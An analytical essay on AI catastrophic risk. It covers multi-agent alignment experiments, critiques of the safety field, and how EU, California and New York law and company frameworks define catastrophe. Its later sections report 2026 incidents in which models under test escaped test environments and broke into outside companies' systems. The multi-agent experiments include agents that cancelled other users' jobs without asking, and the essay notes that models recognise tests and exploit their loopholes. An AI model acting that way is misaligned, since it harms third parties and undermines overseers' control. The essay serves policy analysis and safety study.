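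Jedlička thinks the scenario also underestimates resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same in the 1830s. The workers whom AI threatens are often highly skilled and may be better at organising than those earlier workers were. American screenwriters, for example, won limits on the use of AI in 2023. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-run security forces to predict and suppress unrest, but people would probably start to resist long before such forces existed, while the police were still human. Jedlička is not entirely reassured by this, because a struggle between people who depend on AI and people who have lost out to it could be violent.

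He also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere. Europe, China and the United States regulate AI very differently, and some may protect people's roles better than others. How much this helps depends on whether a cautious country could fall behind the others without serious harm.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Kulveit and colleagues make a better case that people could lose their influence than that they could never regain it.

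### When well-behaved agents work together

Both scenarios assume that systems that look acceptable individually can produce a bad result together. Researchers have begun to test this on a small scale. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams were better at meeting business goals but worse at following ethical guidelines.

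*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the reason. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000.

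No program could both catch 95 per cent of the sepsis cases and stay within the budget, so the agents had to decide which goal mattered more. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95 per cent of the cases means treating at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to $1,445. A program that stayed within the budget could treat only 14 people, and so would miss at least half the cases.

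The researchers gave this task either to a single agent or to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two weaker models. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A team's good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another, and greater capability doesn't reliably help.

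Much of the sepsis gap seems to come from *diffusion of responsibility*, which psychologists have observed in experiments where bystanders fail to help in an emergency because others are present. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients, or try to fix it. Across all the models, single agents did 24 points better than teams, but the difference fell to 4 points when the researchers compared runs that were alike in these three behaviours. The explanation worked less well for the news recommender.

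Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down the safety requirements. The agents had failed mostly because they stuck to their assigned tasks, which is normally what developers want. The models in the intrusions had instead gone beyond their tasks, so training an agent to stay within its limits could conceivably make the problem of sticking too closely to tasks worse.

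The agents in that experiment shared a goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) instead gave each agent a different user to serve and had all the agents draw on a scarce resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. They compared these teams with a single coordinator that served all the users. The figures below are for teams whose agents could message each other.

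| Shared resource | What the score measures | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release queue | Value of merged fixes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

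In a fourth setting, where agents arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did. In the teams, an agent often checked out before reading the message about the request.

The reasons for failure varied. In the computing task, 66 per cent of Sonnet 5 agents acted in teams of four, but only 10 per cent did in teams of sixteen, so no agent was looking after most users' jobs. Some GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without asking, four to seven times per run. In the clinic, Opus 5's agents often had all the facts about an urgent patient but still booked a later day rather than move someone's routine appointment.

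Agents can also do badly together because they think alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes nine agents that choose between two services, one able to complete six jobs and the other two. If each agent independently picks the larger service with a probability of 0.74, the group completes 7.4 jobs on average, which is the best that independent choices can achieve. If all nine act on the same coin toss, with the same 74 per cent chance, the average is:

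0.74 × 6 + 0.26 × 2 ≈ 5.0

Each agent behaves identically in the two cases, so testing one agent couldn't distinguish between them. In the experiment, agents that received different random numbers did better than agents that shared one. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports a similar problem with traffic, where agents that received the same warning tended to react in the same way. In one group of people and agents, the people's journeys averaged 44 minutes and the agents' averaged 80.

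These experiments are good evidence that testing models one at a time isn't enough, but weak evidence for either route to catastrophe. The researchers designed the tasks to create conflicts, Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and simple measures often closed the gap. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success from 71 to 95 per cent, better than the coordinator. But Paliskara and colleagues warn that when different people's agents happen to meet, there may be nobody who can give such instructions or appoint a leader. The coordinator also has a drawback, because it gives one AI system control over everyone's affairs, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

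### Whose harm counts as a catastrophe

Silva and Oduro reject the idea that racial harm matters to safety only if it might lead to something worse. They draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats the white middle-class man as if he stood for humanity. They also rely on Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace the ideas behind much of the AI safety movement to eugenics, through movements such as transhumanism and effective altruism.

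They argue that this narrow picture of humanity shapes what influential researchers regard as a catastrophe. Companies then write that definition into their safety policies, most of which set no trigger for discrimination. The policies influence which tests developers build and which research gets funded. In their account, harm to Black people is therefore still classed as "bias" and treated as less urgent and as somebody else's problem.

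Their paper count supports the last step in this chain. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race in their abstracts, and none mentions Black communities. Of 254 papers that focus on race, three describe racial harm in terms of safety. Several papers found that toxicity filters, and even alignment training, harm speakers of African American English, but presented this as an ethics problem. The gap therefore isn't just due to research on race covering older technology.

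Silva and Oduro admit that some of this follows from their definition of ethics, so they also recorded the wording of each abstract separately from its class. This makes the finding about language more convincing.

The start of the chain has much less support. The abstracts show that race is missing from safety research, but they don't show why. Only about one in nine safety papers mentions harm to any group of people, so a general habit of writing about models instead of people would explain much of the absence. A researcher who cares only about extinction will also leave out most of the harm that AI does to white people. The history that Gebru and Torres describe might explain a blind spot, but an argument about extinction can be sound even if some of the people who inspired it held repugnant views.

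The critique is stronger on recoverability. Humanity survived the Atlantic slave trade and the colonial conquests, and later grew in number and wealth, but many of the peoples who suffered them did not recover. Calling such a disaster recoverable assumes that only the species has to recover, and someone who considers each people separately will reach a different conclusion. Someone who accepts this can still think extinction would be worse, because it would destroy every people at once. But deciding how much effort to put into preventing extinction and how much into reducing present harms then means weighing harm that is happening now against a disaster whose probability nobody knows.

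### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

A more practical complaint is the one Häggström looked into, that talk of extinction distracts from present harm. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued this, as did Gebru and David Thorstad. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument so that each step can be checked. On their account, talk of existential risk has four effects:

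- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate the policy debate and call for self-regulation.
- Companies steer the discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians write laws for future systems instead of present ones.

If it has these effects, the argument goes, then it distracts from present harm.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that some of these things have happened but doubt the critics' explanation. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction spread, but they think ChatGPT explains both more simply. They also argue that more investment needn't distract from current problems, since some of it could pay for work on them. Executives signed the best-known public statement on extinction, but so did many academics and others with no company to promote. These points are fair, but they show only that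 the critics haven't proved their case. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so readers may want to see what people with less of a stake have found.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested part of the claim directly. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and published their analysis plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks to begin with.

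This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines push other worries out of people's minds, and it fits the rise in attention to AI ethics that Häggström noticed in 2023. But money and time are limited in a way that worry isn't. A reader can become more afraid of extinction and stay just as angry about biased hiring software, whereas a foundation that spends £6 million of a £10 million fund on extinction has only £4 million left for everything else. Researchers and parliaments have similarly limited time. Reactions to a few headlines are also weak evidence about the small number of officials, donors and managers who decide how to use these resources.

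Settling the matter would require knowing what the new safety researchers would have done otherwise. Ethics roughly kept its share of the papers in Silva and Oduro's count, which suggests that safety didn't grow by shrinking ethics. But some of those researchers might have chosen ethics if jobs and grants had been available there.

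## What laws and company frameworks count as catastrophic

Researchers disagree about which harms matter most, but legislators have to settle on a definition. The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law on the most capable AI models that defines the kind of risk developers must manage. Large developers set their own definitions in their safety policies. Existential-safety researchers would recognise most of the dangers these definitions cover, although the American laws also apply to disasters far smaller than extinction.

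### Three legal definitions

The EU's AI Act uses the term *systemic risk*, which it defines in *Article 3*. The risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, and it must be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on a model. It must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", because of either the models' reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Human extinction would presumably meet this definition.

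This definition has no minimum number of deaths, and the harm doesn't have to happen all at once, so it could cover the slow damage to society that Kasirzadeh describes. Recital 110, one of the Act's explanatory passages, mentions major accidents but also harm to democratic processes and the spread of discriminatory content. It's less clear whether ordinary discrimination counts. A biased model used by thousands of employers spreads harm at scale, but much weaker programs also discriminate, so a developer could argue that the risk isn't specific to the most advanced models.

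The EU's 2025 Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, is narrower in practice. According to CSET, developers who follow it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They are also expected to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but developers who don't search carefully for discrimination will probably overlook much of it.

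California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, uses the term *catastrophic risk* and puts numbers on it. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), this is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of these ways:

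- It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has almost exactly the same definition (New York State Senate). An earlier version used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 deaths, according to a comparison on the legal news site Mondaq. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

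| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Systemic risk | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |
| Harms that count | Harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society | Death, serious injury or property damage | Same as California |
| Minimum size | No figure | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Same as California |
| Must it be a single incident? | No | Yes | Yes |
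| How the model causes it | Through capabilities at the level of the most advanced models | Weapons help, unsupervised attacks or crimes, or evading control | Same as California |
| Largest fine | 3% of yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Fifty deaths is roughly the toll of a very bad coach crash, and extinction would kill about 160 million times as many people. The American legislators drew their list of causes from existential safety concerns but set the threshold for harm at the scale of an ordinary disaster. This is reasonable, because a law that applied only to irreversible catastrophes could never be enforced after one happened.

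The list of causes leaves out a lot, though. Suppose a medical chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a drug and 60 patients in one hospital die. The death toll exceeds the threshold, but the risk isn't "catastrophic" under California's law because the chatbot didn't help with a weapon, commit a crime unsupervised or escape anyone's control. If a chatbot encouraged 60 lonely users to harm themselves over a year, that would fall outside the definition too, partly because the harm wouldn't come from a single incident. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear would be excluded for the same reason, however far it went. Other laws, including those on product liability, may still apply to such cases.

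California and New York also set the baseline for judging a model's marginal risk. Their definitions exclude information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A developer can therefore point to a textbook but not to a rival's chatbot, which makes it harder for companies to excuse each new release by comparing it with the last one.

### How a frontier safety framework works

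In a frontier safety framework, a developer names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold, tests its models, and commits to particular safeguards if a model reaches the threshold. For example, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking. Tests on simulated networks provide evidence about this capability, and a model at that level needs stronger safeguards and security controls.

When a test is inconclusive, whether a company adds safeguards depends on what it requires proof of. Suppose its threshold is a doubling of a novice's chance of success in the laboratory. The trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to show whether models had that effect. After such a result, a company would add safeguards if it required proof that its model was below the threshold, but not if it waited for proof that the model had crossed it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,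 2026) describes several companies that added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons. It also warns that tests before release have become less reliable, because models more often recognise them and exploit their loopholes.

Another weakness of capability thresholds is that they measure what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. Two models might be equally good at hacking, but one might stop when it notices its target is real while the other might carry on. A framework based only on hacking ability would treat them the same way.

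Companies first adopted these policies voluntarily, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated one in 2025. California now requires every developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish and follow a framework for the models it trains with the most computing power, and New York will do the same. But both states let developers choose their own thresholds. Since New York can fine a company for breaking its own framework, a company takes less legal risk by promising less. Publication lets outsiders notice weak promises, although companies may black out passages to protect trade secrets or security.

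Most frameworks cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but have no trigger for discrimination. Silva and Oduro mention two exceptions. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used for AI, includes "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an independent ethics committee. Cohere, a Canadian developer, includes harm from ordinary, non-malicious use, such as discriminatory outcomes.

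An if-then rule needs only something to measure and a limit, so it could cover discrimination even though discrimination isn't a capability that suddenly appears. In 1978 American regulators adopted a rule of thumb for hiring, which treats it as a possible sign of discrimination if an employer selects one group at less than four fifths of the rate of the most successful group. An employer that interviews 60 per cent of the men who apply and 45 per cent of the women falls below that limit, because 45/60 = 0.75. A developer could run the same check before selling a model for hiring. Companies have no technical need to leave discrimination out of their frameworks. They do so because of what they think a framework is for, and they could defend that choice on grounds of severity.

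### What official bodies include under safety

The *International AI Safety Report* is meant to inform governments, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. Its 2026 edition covers more risks than most company frameworks do. It divides them into malicious use (scams and manipulation as well as cyberattacks and weapons), malfunctions (from everyday unreliability to loss of control) and systemic risks (effects on jobs and human autonomy). The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, applying it to a model that helps someone make a nerve agent, which the report classes as malicious use. Kasirzadeh and Raymond Douglas, who have both written about slow routes to catastrophe, are among the contributors.

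Even so, the 2026 edition is narrower than the previous one, which also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio says it now focuses on risks from the most advanced AI because careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest. A separate United Nations panel is supposed to cover the broader concerns.

Britain had made a similar change a year earlier. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute wouldn't focus on bias or freedom of speech. Both changes moved official safety work away from AI ethics, but they didn't necessarily move it towards existential safety. A government needs a simulated network to test models on just as much if it wants to protect banks from hackers as if it is worried about loss of control.

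The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, grades companies separately on current harms and existential safety in its AI Safety Index. The existential safety grade depends largely on whether a company has a credible plan for controlling much more capable systems. In the December 2025 edition, the best overall grade was a C+, and no company got more than a D for existential safety. Separate grades are useful because a single average could hide the fact that a company protects its present customers well but has no plan for the systems it intends to build next.

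### The 2026 intrusions under these rules

In 2026, models under test broke into outside companies' systems. Their conduct seems to fit the California and New York definitions, because they carried out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, but the damage was far too small to qualify. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and nothing suggests losses anywhere near $1 billion.

Developers also have to report *critical safety incidents*, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to bring it out doesn't count. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, so on a plain reading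 it wouldn't have had to report them. Large developers must still explain how they manage the risk of a model circumventing oversight during internal use, and they normally send California a summary of their assessments every three months.

EU law sets no minimum number of deaths, but it may not apply to models that are still in testing.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the Commission's AI Office some documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The first requests under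 the new powers asked, among other things, whether developers run their models in environments that the models can't break out of. Formal investigations of both companies could open in December or slip to January, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission itself says only that it is assessing their replies.

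The companies' best legal argument comes from the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Some lawyers say this means the Act does not cover testing. The exemption better fits the unreleased models, which include one of Anthropic's and the internal research model that had the broadest confirmed role in OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. It is much harder to apply to a model that a company was already selling when it ran the test.

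The Commission reads the law more broadly. It told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that a developer's duties last from the start of a model's main pretraining run until its retirement, and include managing the risk of loss of control. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment even though they happened during internal research. Andrš (*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, 2026) also argues that the Act may cover models that never leave the company.

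The Commission has already said that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an earlier incident in May, when its models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. This suggests the Commission thinks at least some duties apply during testing. But even people who agree with the Commission see gaps. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the attack on Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

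Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is basically product legislation, built around the moment a company puts a product on the market. This makes sense for most of what mainstream LLM safety deals with, since a chatbot can mislead customers only after its release, but much less sense for loss of control. A model that can break out of its test environment is dangerous before its release. It may even be most dangerous then, because the developer doesn't yet know what it can do and may have turned off its safeguards to find out. The American definitions cover this better because they explicitly include development and internal use.

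Even if the Commission won the legal argument, it might not have a good remedy. Its strongest power is to restrict or recall a model, but Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin points out that a company can say it has fixed the problem or switched to another model. He would like regulators to specify what they can require, such as cutting models off from the internet until the company has dealt with the fault. Cutting off internet access would probably have prevented Anthropic's four incidents at little expense.

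### Does the law pay for neglected research?

Critch expected certain neglected research to become valuable because of governance demand, meaning public pressure on companies to control what their technology does. The EU's Code of Practice contains a mechanism of this kind. Under its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories accept that they will often have to use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If a university laboratory publishes a much better way to contain or monitor a model, those companies may have to adopt it, so researchers can raise the legal standard without new legislation.

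There is little evidence that law has already had this effect. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers had begun to publish frameworks voluntarily, so the law mostly made an existing practice compulsory. This fits Critch's view that companies find it harder to call a demand unreasonable once one of them has met it. But it means the companies' own policies, and the researchers who argued for them, had established much of the practice before the law existed. Silva and Oduro's count of papers ends in 2025, too early to show any response to the Commission's new powers.

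The size of the penalty affects how much research a company can justify funding to avoid it. A company with a yearly turnover of $20 billion could face an EU fine of up to $600 million, which would justify hiring many people to work on containment. New York's maximum fine for a repeated violation is $3 million, which the same company takes in about every 80 minutes. That fine might embarrass the company but is too small to justify an expensive research programme by itself.

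Demand will probably grow most for containment, monitoring and outside testing, because the Commission is asking about them and the intrusions exposed weaknesses in them. These areas should therefore become less neglected than when Silva and Oduro found two conference papers on control. Donors interested in funding such work should now check whether a company would have to do it anyway.

Companies still have no obvious legal reason to fund other research. A company has to satisfy regulators about its current models, so it gains little legally from a method that will matter only for much more capable systems, and regulators can't require a method that nobody has invented. Harm that arises when many people's agents interact is hard to assign to any one developer, as in the experiments where agents competed for a clinic's appointments. Developers with less than $500 million in revenue don't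 have to publish a framework in California or New York, although SB 53 says that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future. The American laws on advanced models do little about racial harm, though employers and lenders still have to obey laws against discrimination.

The thresholds may be the most important gap. California and New York require developers to set them but don't say how. Developers have every reason to study whether their models stay below their own thresholds, but very little reason to study whether those thresholds are too high. People outside the companies would have to fund research on that second question, and would need enough access to the models to do it properly.
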